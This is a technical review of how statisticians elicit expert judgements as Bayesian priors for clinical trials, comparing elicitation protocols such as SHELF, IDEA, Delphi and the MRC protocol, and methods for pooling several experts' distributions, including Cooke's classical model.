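In the example, the answers are 5, 7, 2 and 4 months. The software fits a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities, to the median survival time and another to the extra time. It treats each "most likely" answer as the peak and each "optimistic" answer as the 75th percentile. It then draws many pairs of times from these distributions and converts each pair into Weibull parameters. If half of the patients have died by time m and three-quarters by time q, then κ = log 2 / log(q/m). With m = 5 and q = 7 months, κ is about 2.1.

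Two decisions in this translation affect the prior considerably. First, Prajapati and colleagues read "optimistic" as the 75th percentile to keep priors from becoming too narrow. This reading gives the median survival time a standard deviation of 2.1 months. If a doctor meant something closer to the 95th percentile, the prior should be about half as wide.

The analyst must also decide how the extra time changes with the median. Under the additive scheme, the extra time stays at about two months, so if half of the patients die by three months instead of five, κ drops from 2.1 to 1.4. Under the multiplicative scheme, the extra time stays at 40% of the median, so κ is 2.1 whatever the median is. The analyst can't tell from the answers to the four questions which scheme the doctor would accept, but a facilitator could find out by asking the third question again with a different median.

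Prajapati and colleagues used the additive scheme to ask six experts on a rare childhood cancer about the time until the disease progressed. Five gave a most likely median of between one and three months, and the other gave eight. The answers also implied disagreement about the course of the disease, which the experts had not been asked about. The first expert's most likely answers, one month and three more, imply κ = 0.5 and a falling hazard, while the second expert's, eight months and four more, imply κ = 1.7 and a rising hazard.

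In simulations with ten patients and a true shape parameter of 1.15, the average estimate was 1.19 with elicited priors and 1.31 with vague ones. With 50 patients, the two averages were almost the same. But the simulated experts based their answers on 100 patients drawn from the true distribution, so the results show what a well-informed expert could contribute, and real doctors may know less.

Pitt and Goudie (2026), in *A Bayesian Prevalence Incidence Cure model for estimating survival*, ask for the median time to the event instead of λ, but for a 95% interval on the shape itself, because a clinician may know whether the event becomes more or less frequent with time. Engineers who study the ageing of machines often ask for the shape directly too. However, knowing the direction still leaves a wide range of possible shapes. If median survival is three years, shapes of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 imply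 that 10%, 5% and 1.5% of patients are alive at ten years, and a doctor who is sure that the hazard rises may be unable to choose between the last two shapes.

Analysts also have to check which version of the Weibull formula their software uses. Oakley and colleagues write (t/λ)^κ, while Prajapati and colleagues write λt^κ. For the patients with 80% and 30% survival, λ is 4.2 in the first version and 0.22 in the second, so a prior built for one version would be badly wrong in the other.

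### The dispute over hazard ratios

A hazard ratio is the hazard on a new treatment divided by the hazard on the control, so 0.6 means that patients on the new treatment die at 60% of the control rate. It belongs to the model scale, but doctors often read hazard ratios in trial reports. At GSK, experts planning a cardiovascular trial were comfortable giving hazard ratios directly because earlier trials of competing drugs had reported them. For a rare disease with no such trials, the facilitators asked what proportion of patients would get worse within 18 months on placebo, and by what fraction the drug would reduce that proportion.

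If the hazards are constant, those two answers determine the hazard ratio. Suppose 40% of placebo patients get worse and the drug cuts this by a quarter, to 30%. The hazard ratio is log 0.70 / log 0.60, or 0.70. If 80% of placebo patients get worse and the drug again cuts this by a quarter, to 60%, the hazard ratio is 0.57. An expert who keeps the relative reduction fixed as the placebo rate varies is therefore changing the hazard ratio, and vice versa.

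Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance methods for designing a clinical trial with a delayed treatment effect*, elicit the hazard ratio directly to calculate assurance, the probability that a planned trial will succeed after allowing for uncertainty about the treatment. Some cancer immunotherapies take months to work, so the survival curves of the two groups run together at first and separate later. A model with a Weibull curve for each group and a delay has five unknown parameters. The statisticians chose to ask about the hazard ratio rather than median survival or the largest gap between the curves because they had found that experts preferred to talk about hazard ratios.

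Salsbury and colleagues gave both groups the same Weibull shape, which keeps the hazard ratio constant after the delay, so one ratio is enough. They took the control group's parameters from earlier trials and assumed that the hazard ratio did not depend on them. In their hypothetical example, an expert gives a 90% probability that the survival curves separate and, if they do, a 70% probability that the separation is delayed. The expert's quartiles are 3, 4 and 5 months for the length of the delay, and 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7 for the hazard ratio after it. When they fitted the model to three sets of immunotherapy data, forcing the shapes to be equal hardly changed the calculated power of a trial.

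In their guide to extrapolation, Oakley and colleagues advise against eliciting a hazard ratio for that purpose. They accept it for trial planning and cite Salsbury's work as an example. They object that a single hazard ratio assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio stays the same over time. This assumption is harder to believe for the decade after a trial than for the trial itself, and the trial data may already contradict it.

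Estimates of long-term survival can depend heavily on whether the treatment benefit is assumed to last. Suppose the control hazard is constant and half of the control patients survive two years, so that 3% survive ten. If the hazard ratio stays at 0.6 throughout, 12.5% of treated patients survive ten years. If the benefit stops after two years, 4% do. A two-year trial would produce the same data in either case, so assuming a lasting benefit would not affect the planning of that trial, but it would triple the estimate of ten-year survival.

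Jeremy Oakley is an author of both works, and the two positions are compatible once the purpose is clear. It remains unsettled whether experts judge hazard ratios well. Morgan and colleagues found publications that treat the hazard ratio as an observable quantity, while Oakley and colleagues say it is not directly observable. The preference that Salsbury and colleagues report shows that experts will answer questions about hazard ratios, but it is weak evidence that their answers are accurate. Facilitators can at least convert the hazard ratio back into survival. With no delay, a hazard ratio of 0.6 turns control survival of 50% into 66%, and an expert who finds 66% absurd should reconsider the ratio.

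### Quantities that depend on each other

When a model has several unknown quantities, a separate prior for each is not enough. *Multivariate normal copula*, a guide to the SHELF software, has an example with two proportions. The expert's quartiles are 12%, 15% and 20% for one, and 15%, 20% and 25% for the other. Suppose these are the response rates on an old drug and a new one. If the expert's opinions about them are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that the old drug is better. If the separate priors stay the same but the correlation is 0.8, because whatever makes patients respond well to one drug also helps with the other, the chance is about one in six.

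A facilitator can deal with dependence by asking about quantities that are nearly independent. At GSK, the experts discussed whether the absolute or the relative difference between treatments depended less on the control response, and then gave a prior for that difference. Alternatively, the facilitator asks for the response on the new drug assuming a particular control response. For studies of several doses, where the parameters of the usual model are highly correlated and unfamiliar to doctors, the team asked for the response at chosen doses and derived the parameters from the answers.

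In *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2021) used two formal methods to elicit judgements about fevipiprant, an asthma drug that Novartis was developing. The company wanted to estimate the probability that its final trials would succeed. The main outcome in those trials was the rate of asthma attacks, which no earlier trial of the drug had measured. One earlier trial had measured eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in patients' sputum, and other drugs that lower the eosinophil count tend to prevent attacks.

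Five company experts met for four hours, and the facilitator began with conditional questions. In earlier data, fevipiprant had reduced eosinophils by an estimated 66%, with an 80% interval from 52% to 76%. The experts rounded this to 65% and, assuming that reduction, judged how much the drug would reduce attacks. They agreed on a 30% probability that attacks would fall by less than 25%, a 50% probability of less than 35%, and a 30% probability of more than 40%. A beta distribution scaled to the range from 0 to 70% fitted these judgements, with a median of 33%.

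Next the experts gave only the median reduction in attacks for eosinophil reductions of 50%, 75%, 60% and 70%, in that order. The statisticians constructed the rest of each distribution by moving the first distribution to the new median and keeping its spread constant on a logarithmic scale. This implied more uncertainty at 75% than at 50%, which no expert had stated. The facilitator pointed this out, and the experts confirmed that it matched their beliefs. To produce the prior for attacks, the computer then repeatedly drew an eosinophil reduction from the earlier data and a reduction in attacks given that value.

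Conditional questions suit cases like this, in which one quantity helps to cause the other. The trials also measured lung function, and neither outcome naturally came first, so the group used a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. The experts gave a distribution for each effect and then the concordance probability, which is the probability that the effects were both above or both below their medians. With a normal copula, a concordance probability c corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(c − ½)) between the underlying normal variables, so 50% means no correlation and 75% means a correlation of 0.71.

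The method needs only one extra judgement for a pair of quantities, but it becomes difficult with more than three. Suppose an expert gives a concordance of 80% for A and B, 80% for B and C, and 50% for A and C. A and B disagree 20% of the time, as do B and C, so A and C must agree at least 60% of the time, and the expert has to revise at least one of the figures. The normal copula also restricts how the quantities can vary together, for instance at extreme values, and one probability per pair is not enough to check that restriction.

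Holzhauer and colleagues report that the experts' judgements, made before the final trials finished, agreed well with the results. This is encouraging, but it concerns a single drug and does not show how much the way dependence was handled contributed to the agreement.

### Checking the prior by simulating patients

Analysts can test a whole translation at once with prior predictive simulation. They repeatedly draw a set of parameters from the prior and use the model to simulate patients with those parameters. The expert then reviews the results on the natural scale. Under the normal prior for the log-odds with a standard deviation of 10, about 72% of simulated trials of 20 patients would end with either all or none of the patients in remission, a result a doctor could reject without knowing any statistics.

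Prajapati and colleagues ended each interview by showing the expert histograms of simulated patients, and accepted the prior only if the expert found them reasonable. The expert had already seen the fitted priors for the median and for the time by which three-quarters of patients would have progressed. Simulated patients vary by chance as well as through uncertainty about the parameters, so a small simulated trial can look implausible even when the prior is sensible. Very large simulated groups, or the survival curves themselves, show only the uncertainty about the parameters.

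*elicito* (2025) describes a Python package that simulates from the model and searches for the prior whose simulated quantities best match the expert's answers. In one example, the expert gives quartiles for four quantities, or 12 numbers, and the program finds the seven values that define the priors of a regression model. This works even when no formula converts the answers into the parameters. A prior that closely matches the answers may still be wrong about other quantities, so the expert should also see some that were not used in the fitting. In the Weibull example, the doctor would see the survival that the prior implies at ten years as well as at one and five.

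## How the main protocols run an elicitation

Besides asking good questions, analysts running an elicitation have to choose the experts, decide what evidence the experts see and whether they may talk to one another, and combine their answers into one distribution. Analysts who make these decisions as they go along can influence the result without noticing, so a protocol requires them to decide beforehand.

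Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) wrote *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* for a task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research. They call an elicitation structured if the team prepares a protocol in advance and uses it. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, use a stricter definition that requires more than one expert, no unstructured round-table discussion, and questions whose answers someone could in principle check.

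The task force compares five protocols: SHELF, IDEA, a modified Delphi, a reference protocol funded by the UK's Medical Research Council (MRC), and Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their answers to seed questions. Most published health-care elicitations follow none of them exactly, and the MYPAN statisticians devised their own.

In the main protocols, the team defines the quantity, collects the evidence, recruits and trains experts, and has each expert answer alone before hearing from the others. It then combines the answers into one distribution and records how it did so. The protocols differ mainly in what happens between an expert's first private answer and the final distribution.

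### Preparing the question and the evidence

Experts who understand a question differently will seem to disagree about the facts. "Remission on the drug" might mean remission by six months or at any time, and might or might not include patients who stop taking it. In SHELF, the experts must all agree on a written definition before they give any numbers. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) advises having two independent specialists check the wording.

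It also helps to ask experts only for what the data cannot supply. O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes a SHELF workshop he ran in 2014 for a project on England's future health workforce. The planners wanted to know how many long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. That number depends on the size of the age group, the rate of such conditions in 2012, and how much the rate changes. Good data existed for the first two, so the five experts judged only the percentage change in the rate.

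To counter availability bias, the team summarises the relevant studies in an evidence dossier and sends a draft to the experts, who add anything missing. *Pain score distribution*, a SHELF study of two elbow operations, shows that a list of published results may not be enough. The experts had to judge pain on a 50-point scale, but earlier studies had used an 11-point scale or categories such as "mild" and "severe". The team included a study that measured pain both on the 50-point scale and in categories, so that the experts could convert between them.

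If the main study in a shared dossier is misleading, all the experts may make the same mistake, and their agreement will then look more reassuring than it should. Oakley and colleagues point out that preparing the dossier for a NICE submission takes little extra work, because the company has to review the clinical literature anyway.

### Recruiting and training experts

Hanea and colleagues report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlate with how well people judge uncertain facts. They recommend recruiting people of different ages, backgrounds and experience. Oakley and colleagues warn companies against relying on their existing contacts or inviting only the most senior doctors. They allow about three months to find experts and agree on dates.

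Experts can also have motivational biases, which come from what they want to be true or stand to gain. A doctor who helped run a drug's trial may be too optimistic about the drug, even if its maker didn't pay them, but may also know more about it than anyone else. Oakley and colleagues would include some people with experience of the new treatment, since a panel without them would lack credibility, and balance them with others who have been less involved with it. They would publish the experts' names and conflicts of interest but keep individual judgements anonymous. Jiang and colleagues give priority to impartial experts who had no part in the trial, but these may be hard to find when only a few doctors treat the disease.

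Declaring a conflict of interest lets readers allow for its effect, even though the effect remains. But when Oakley and colleagues reviewed six published elicitations of long-term survival, none stated whether the organisers had checked for conflicts beforehand.

Relying on volunteers is another source of bias, because doctors who are keen to take part may have stronger opinions about the treatment. Researchers planning a trial in a rare childhood bone disease therefore selected experts at random. When there are too few experts for random selection, Jiang and colleagues suggest recording why people decline, in case their reasons are related to their views.

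Few clinicians have expressed their uncertainty as a distribution, so training normally includes a practice question. Jiang and colleagues suggest asking for tomorrow's temperature at noon. Oakley and colleagues prefer a question closer to the real task, such as one about the hidden later part of a published survival curve, which the facilitator reveals after the experts answer. Sometimes the experts also need training in the outcome. Before the workshop described in *Response (minimum clinically relevant change) in ASD symptoms after an intervention*, the experts reviewed the rules of the autism symptom rating scale and scored two cases, which showed whether they were using the scale in the same way.

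Written instructions may not be enough to prepare experts for an elicitation. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried its version of Delphi, it emailed the experts detailed guidance. O'Hagan reports that their answers showed they had either not read the guidance or not fully understood it. This led to an online course that experts can now take beforehand.

### SHELF: agreeing on what an impartial observer would think

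In a SHELF workshop, a facilitator leads the discussion and a recorder takes notes. The experts review the dossier and privately write down their plausible limits. The facilitator then announces the lowest and highest limits given, and the experts may widen their own. Next, the experts privately give their quartiles or tertiles, and the facilitator shows everyone's judgements together.

This example from Oakley and colleagues concerns the percentage of patients alive at some later date:

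| Expert | Lower limit | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| C | 8% | 12% | 15% | 18% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 17% | 20% | 23% | 30% |

Expert A rules out survival above 15%, while C gives it a probability of 50% and D more than 75%. The facilitator asks A to explain, then invites C and D to reply. Perhaps A relied on a study that the others consider irrelevant. Asking why B's median is 12% and C's is 15% is less useful. Oakley and colleagues generally look for cases where one expert's upper quartile is above another's upper limit, or one's lower quartile is below another's lower limit. By that rule, B and D should also compare reasons.

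During the discussion, the facilitator encourages quiet members to speak and stops people from repeating themselves. O'Hagan reminds facilitators that an argument is no stronger when two people make it. The recorder writes down the arguments but not who made them.

The experts will probably still disagree at the end. The facilitator accepts this and asks them what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after reading the dossier and listening to the discussion. This imaginary person would see some merit in every expert's opinion but give more weight to the better-supported ones. Any important disagreement that remained would make the observer more uncertain.

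The facilitator now asks the experts what probability the observer would give to specific ranges of values. For the four experts above, the ranges might be survival of at most 10%, at most 15%, or above 20%. Changing the type of question makes the experts think afresh, whereas asking for the observer's median would tempt them to negotiate a compromise between their own medians. The software fits a curve to the agreed probabilities, and the experts check what the curve implies.

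O'Hagan asks of every combined distribution whose beliefs it describes, and with this device they are the observer's. He says that in his experience the experts have always agreed on the observer's view. That is good evidence that the method produces an answer, but a tired group could also agree by settling on a middle value or following its most forceful member.

Group discussion can also lead to groupthink, in which the wish to agree produces a shared view that is too confident. If the group's distribution is much narrower than the spread of the experts' private judgements, and nothing said in the discussion justifies this, the facilitator should challenge it. In the 2014 workshop, the group gave a 20% probability to a rise of more than 4% in the rate of long-term conditions, although only one expert had privately put it below 25%. When challenged, the experts had reasons for keeping the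 lower figure, but nobody wrote them down. O'Hagan admits that readers of the record will rightly wonder whether the judgement was defensible.

Oakley and colleagues allow two hours for the introduction and training, 15 minutes per quantity for private judgements and an hour to discuss the first quantity. Eliciting a single quantity therefore takes each expert over three hours. The team then needs one to two weeks to finish the report and have the experts review it. The 2014 workshop took a day to produce three distributions. SHELF also needs a facilitator experienced in both the statistics and managing a group.

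### IDEA: answering twice in private

In IDEA, the experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then answer alone again. The analysts combine the second set of answers by formula. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, in that order, and a best estimate, then states their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest.

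Between rounds, the analyst shows everyone's answers as box plots without names, so that experts judge an answer without knowing how senior its author is. The anonymity is partial, because experts who defend an answer aloud reveal that it is theirs. Still, nobody has to negotiate, and experts can change their minds without announcing it.

The second round allows the discussion to affect the result. In one cancer-drug appraisal that Oakley and colleagues reviewed, discussing the combined distribution helped to explain why the experts differed, but they could not then revise their judgements to correct any mistakes the discussion revealed.

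IDEA's four questions are easy to explain, but the resulting intervals are hard to compare because each expert chooses their own confidence level, and one expert's "80%" may mean much the same as another's "95%".

Jiang and colleagues also recommend telling experts how many patients' worth of data their answers represent, and advising them to adjust their estimates so that the prior does not dominate the trial. The feedback is useful, but the advice to adjust seems mistaken. If an expert's knowledge is equivalent to data from 40 patients, a prior equivalent to data from 10 misrepresents it. A trial team that wants a weaker prior can discount the elicited one afterwards, so that readers can see the adjustment.

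According to the primer, preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the elicitation takes two to six weeks, depending on the format. The primer also reports that 15 minutes was generally enough to discuss two quantities, whereas Oakley's team sets aside an hour for one. IDEA can be quicker because the group does not have to reach agreement, but a short discussion may leave errors unchallenged.

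### Modified Delphi: exchanging written answers

Researchers at the RAND Corporation invented Delphi in the 1950s to survey opinion. Experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually without meeting. The classic method continues until they reach consensus, which studies have defined as anything from 51% to 80% agreement. In the European Food Safety Authority's version, experts give probability distributions over a fixed number of rounds, and the analysts then average the results.

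In an example from Soares and colleagues, three melanoma specialists judged how many patients with one advanced form of the disease would develop particular kinds of metastasis. After the first round, they saw one another's anonymised judgements and reasons and revised their own. The analysts averaged the three final distributions.

Delphi prevents a dominant expert from talking over the others, needs no travel, and can include a large panel. But written reasons are often brief and nobody can ask a follow-up question, so a misunderstanding may last through every round. Experts may also move towards the group's average simply because it is the average, which would make the final distribution too narrow.

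### The MRC protocol: no discussion unless it is needed

Bojke and colleagues developed the MRC protocol for health care decisions. They reviewed existing guidelines and found that almost every choice an elicitation team has to make had little empirical evidence behind it. They therefore relied on principles, including fitness for purpose and recording each expert's uncertainty faithfully. In the standard version, subject-matter experts give their judgements individually, and the analysts average the distributions with equal weights.

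Without a group discussion, the experts do not all need to be free at the same time, and no one can pressure anyone else. Their disagreements carry through to the final distribution. A team used the protocol this way for a NICE pilot on new ways of paying for antimicrobials, with each expert working remotely through a web application. However, an expert who has misread the evidence may never find out. Bojke and colleagues accept that group discussion may be necessary when experts are scarce, or for early technologies.

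| Protocol | Contact between experts | Final distribution | Suggested number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Full discussion | The group agrees on an impartial observer's view | 4 to 8 |
| IDEA | Discussion of answers shown without names | Formula applied to second private answers | 10 to 20 |
| Modified Delphi | Written feedback without names | Average of last private answers | 4 to 8, or more |
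| MRC | None in the standard version | Average of private answers | At least 5 |

### Discussion or anonymity

Supporters of discussion argue that experts know different things and can correct one another. Critics reply that junior doctors defer to senior ones and confident speakers have too much influence. Oakley and colleagues add that people from minority backgrounds may feel less comfortable speaking.

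SHELF deals with these problems partly through the choice of whom to invite. O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member of the panel. An eminent expert with immovable opinions can send them in writing for the others to consider. During the meeting, much depends on the facilitator, but Hanea and colleagues know of no study of how facilitators affect group dynamics in elicitation.

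Collecting private first answers is the best-justified safeguard, because it takes little effort and shows how far the discussion moved each person, though not whether they moved because of a good argument or because of who made it. IDEA's private second round further reduces the pressure to defer to colleagues, so it seems the better choice when the panel includes a department head and several of their junior colleagues.

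### Workshop or survey

A survey that experts complete in their own time is the cheapest format, but Oakley and colleagues trust it least. A busy doctor may rush through it, nobody is there to notice a misunderstanding, and experts have little chance to question each other's answers. Oakley and colleagues would accept Delphi for survival questions only if a facilitator interviewed each expert separately. These objections rest mainly on experience, but the food safety authority's failed attempt supports them.

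Jiang and colleagues say that IDEA can be run by email, but that experts then tend to be less engaged. They favour video meetings, having found high engagement in two of their own elicitations, where clinicians could choose among three sessions. Oakley's team held six of its seven SHELF workshops online and found that online meetings could work as well as those in person. A video call therefore seems a reasonable default, since it avoids most travel costs and still lets experts ask questions.

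Some teams combine formats. In *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, a study of a complication of Crohn's disease, specialists completed a questionnaire before a one-day workshop in London. At the workshop, each specialist met individually with a statistician to check and adjust the resulting priors for placebo and seven treatments. The statistician could correct a specialist's misunderstandings about probability, but probably not mistakes about the disease.

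Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable, but a SHELF group could discuss far fewer. O'Hagan suggests holding a workshop on some of the quantities, then sending the same experts a Delphi questionnaire about the rest. The workshop gives them training that an email cannot reliably provide.

### How many experts

The MRC protocol recommends at least five experts, while Oakley and colleagues tentatively suggest at least three. They compare this with asking one expert for an opinion and two others to assess it independently, and they advise recruiting more if possible. Hanea and colleagues cite simulations and experiments in which averages became fairly stable with five to 12 people. Smaller groups were sensitive to outliers, and each person beyond the twelfth added very little.

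These numbers differ partly because the protocols use experts differently. In an equally weighted average, an eccentric expert has a third of the weight on a panel of three but less than 7% on a panel of 15. In a SHELF workshop, the other experts can question the eccentric view, but it would be hard for 15 people to all take part. Oakley and colleagues know of no study that compares panels of different sizes using the same protocol and questions.

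Adding experts gives less new information than adding patients when the experts rely on the same evidence. A thousand doctors who had all read the same small trial could not determine the remission rate. Oakley and colleagues would sometimes prefer three independent experts to four who had worked together on one study.

### Choosing a protocol

The task force makes no firm recommendations because there is little or no evidence that one protocol gives better results than another. A proper comparison would need to randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and ask them questions whose answers later become known. O'Hagan notes that researchers have considered this impractical, but he still calls it a neglected area.

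Soares and colleagues do suggest which protocols might suit particular circumstances:

- **Little time:** the MRC protocol, because the experts do not have to meet or answer repeatedly.
- **Rare diseases and new technologies:** SHELF, or the MRC protocol with group discussion, because each expert knows little and can learn from the others.
- **Deciding whether to fund more research:** a method that does not seek consensus, because disagreement between experts is part of the uncertainty that research might reduce.
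- **Decisions that need wide support:** modified Delphi, which can include many experts.

The suggestion for rare diseases conflicts with the primer, where Jiang and colleagues recommend IDEA. They reject Cooke's model because it needs seed questions, which are hard to write when few facts about a disease are known. This is a strong objection. They reject SHELF because they say it requires a face-to-face meeting, which would be too expensive for experts scattered around the world. That objection is much weaker now that Oakley's team has run most of its SHELF workshops online.

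IDEA is easier to schedule than SHELF, even when nobody has to travel. In SHELF, the whole panel has to attend the same final discussion. IDEA does not require a group to agree on a final distribution, so the team can hold several small sessions in different time zones and combine the answers afterwards. But experts in separate sessions hear different arguments, so a point that would have changed everyone's mind may reach only some of them.

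## Combining several experts into one prior

Most trial analyses use a single prior, but a panel of experts usually gives several distributions. In behavioural aggregation, the experts themselves agree on one distribution, as a SHELF group does when it describes an impartial observer's view. In mathematical aggregation, the analysts combine the experts' individual distributions with a formula. Different formulas can produce very different priors from the same expert distributions.

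### Linear and logarithmic pools

Write f_i(θ) for expert i's distribution and w_i for the weight the analysts give that expert, with the weights adding up to one. The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average:

f(θ) = Σ_i w_i f_i(θ)

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the total probability is one:

f(θ) ∝ Π_i f_i(θ)^(w_i)

Suppose Doctor A expects 30% of patients to reach remission on a new drug, Doctor B expects 70%, and each opinion is equivalent to data from 20 patients. A's prior is a beta distribution with a = 6 and b = 14, and B's has a = 14 and b = 6. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool averages the parameters, which gives a beta distribution with a = b = 10. The linear pool is half of A's curve plus half of B's, which is not a beta distribution.

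| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 10 | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| Central 90% interval | 15–48% | 52–85% | 18–82% | 32–68% |
| Probability of a rate between 40% and 60% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 63% |

The linear pool preserves the disagreement, with one peak near 28% and another near 72%, and is more than twice as wide as either doctor's distribution. The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 50%, is hardly wider than one doctor's distribution, and gives a 63% probability to a range that both doctors thought unlikely. If the two priors were normal curves of equal width, the logarithmic pool would keep that width however far apart they were.

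A single expert who gives a value a low probability can also greatly reduce its probability in the logarithmic pool. In an example from Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the arithmetic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.5, but the geometric mean is about 0.1. If one expert gives a value zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, and if two experts' ranges do not overlap, the pool does not exist. For these reasons, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) used only linear pools in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*.

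Some analysts average the experts' percentiles instead, which is easy in a spreadsheet but can produce absurd results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes one expert whose 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another whose runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and lies outside both.

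Teams using IDEA often average the experts' percentiles. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) compared this method with a linear pool, using the answers of eight groups of experts. In the median group, the 90% intervals contained 77% of the true values with averaged percentiles and 85% with a linear pool.

### Pooling before or after the data arrive

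Suppose ten patients take the drug and three reach remission. The analysts can pool the two priors and update the pooled prior, or update each doctor's prior separately and pool the two posteriors.

| Analysis | Mean remission rate | Probability that the rate is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A's prior alone | 30% | 1% |
| Doctor B's prior alone | 57% | 77% |
| Linear pool, then update | 32% | 8% |
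| Update, then linear pool | 43% | 39% |
| Logarithmic pool, in either order | 43% | 23% |

With a linear pool, the result depends on whether the analysts pool or update first. If they pool first, Bayes' theorem multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that the expert's prior gave to the observed data. Doctor A's prior made three remissions in ten about ten times as probable as Doctor B's did, so A's weight rises from 50% to 91%. If the analysts update first, both doctors keep a weight of 50%, even though A predicted the data much better.

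With a logarithmic pool, pooling before or after updating gives the same result, because the likelihood enters each expert's posterior once and is unchanged when raised to weights that add up to one. This property, called "externally Bayesian", is one of the arguments Colson and Cooke report for geometric averaging, but it is a weak reason to accept the overconfident compromise in the first table. For a trial that uses a linear pool, pooling before updating makes more sense, because an expert who predicted the data badly then gets less weight. The trial team should fix the order before seeing any data, since here the choice changes the probability of a rate above 50% from 8% to 39%.

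### Cooke's classical model

Giving experts equal weights assumes they are equally good at judging uncertainty. Roger Cooke's classical model instead tests them with seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know but the experts do not. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer questions about the same subject whose answers will come out shortly after the elicitation, such as a vaccination rate due in next month's official report. They would use known facts from a related subject only as a last resort. Early guidance recommended eight to ten seed questions, but they recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more.

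For every question, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the four intervals. Write p_k for these expected shares and s_k for the shares the expert actually achieves on M seed questions. The mismatch is

I(s, p) = Σ_k s_k log(s_k / p_k)

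which is zero for a perfect match. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2M × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value of that test, meaning the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score, which compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over a range covering all the experts' answers plus 10% at each end. If r_k is the share of that range in interval k, the score for one question is Σ_k p_k log(p_k / r_k), and the analysts average it over the questions. For a percentage ranging from 0 to 100, 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. Values of 15,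 17 and 75 also score about 1.15, despite the wide interval, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Here is an invented example with ten seed questions and a cut-off of 0.05:

| | Expert X | Expert Y | Expert Z | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
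| Answers below the 5th percentile | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2M × I(s, p) | 0.89 | 2.98 | 15.0 | |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 | |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 | 2.00 | |
| Weight | 50% | 50% | 0% | |

Expert Z gives the narrowest distributions, but six of the ten true answers fall outside Z's 90% intervals. Even without the cut-off, Z's weight would be only 0.4%. Expert Y has a lower calibration score than X but makes up for this by being twice as informative. The analysts then use the weights in a linear pool for the questions they want answered.

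Analysts usually let the software choose the cut-off. It tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, pools the experts who pass, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. This sometimes gives one expert all the weight. Analysts can also recalculate the information score for each question, so that experts have less influence on questions where they express more uncertainty.

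A p-value is an odd basis for weighting experts. With ten questions, nobody can score above 0.83, because a higher score would require a fractional number of answers to fall in an interval. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 90% intervals and differed only in four medians. The expert whose four medians were exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the scoring rule counts an exact hit as falling below the median. Hanea and Nane advise against treating such a difference as meaningful, but the formula would give the higher-scoring expert about twice the weight if both were equally informative.

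### Do performance weights work?

Experts vary in how well they judge uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and about three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Pooled distributions are much better calibrated. Hanea and Nane examined 222 pooled distributions from 74 studies, some with equal weights and others with performance weights, and 6.7% scored below 0.05.

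Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each study. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its scrambled versions, whereas chance would produce only two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck alone could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

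Ten questions may not be enough for analysts to identify the better experts. Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They scored each pool by multiplying its calibration and information scores. On the same questions used to set the weights, performance-weighted pools scored higher than equally weighted pools in all but one study, and their score was typically 3.4 times as high.

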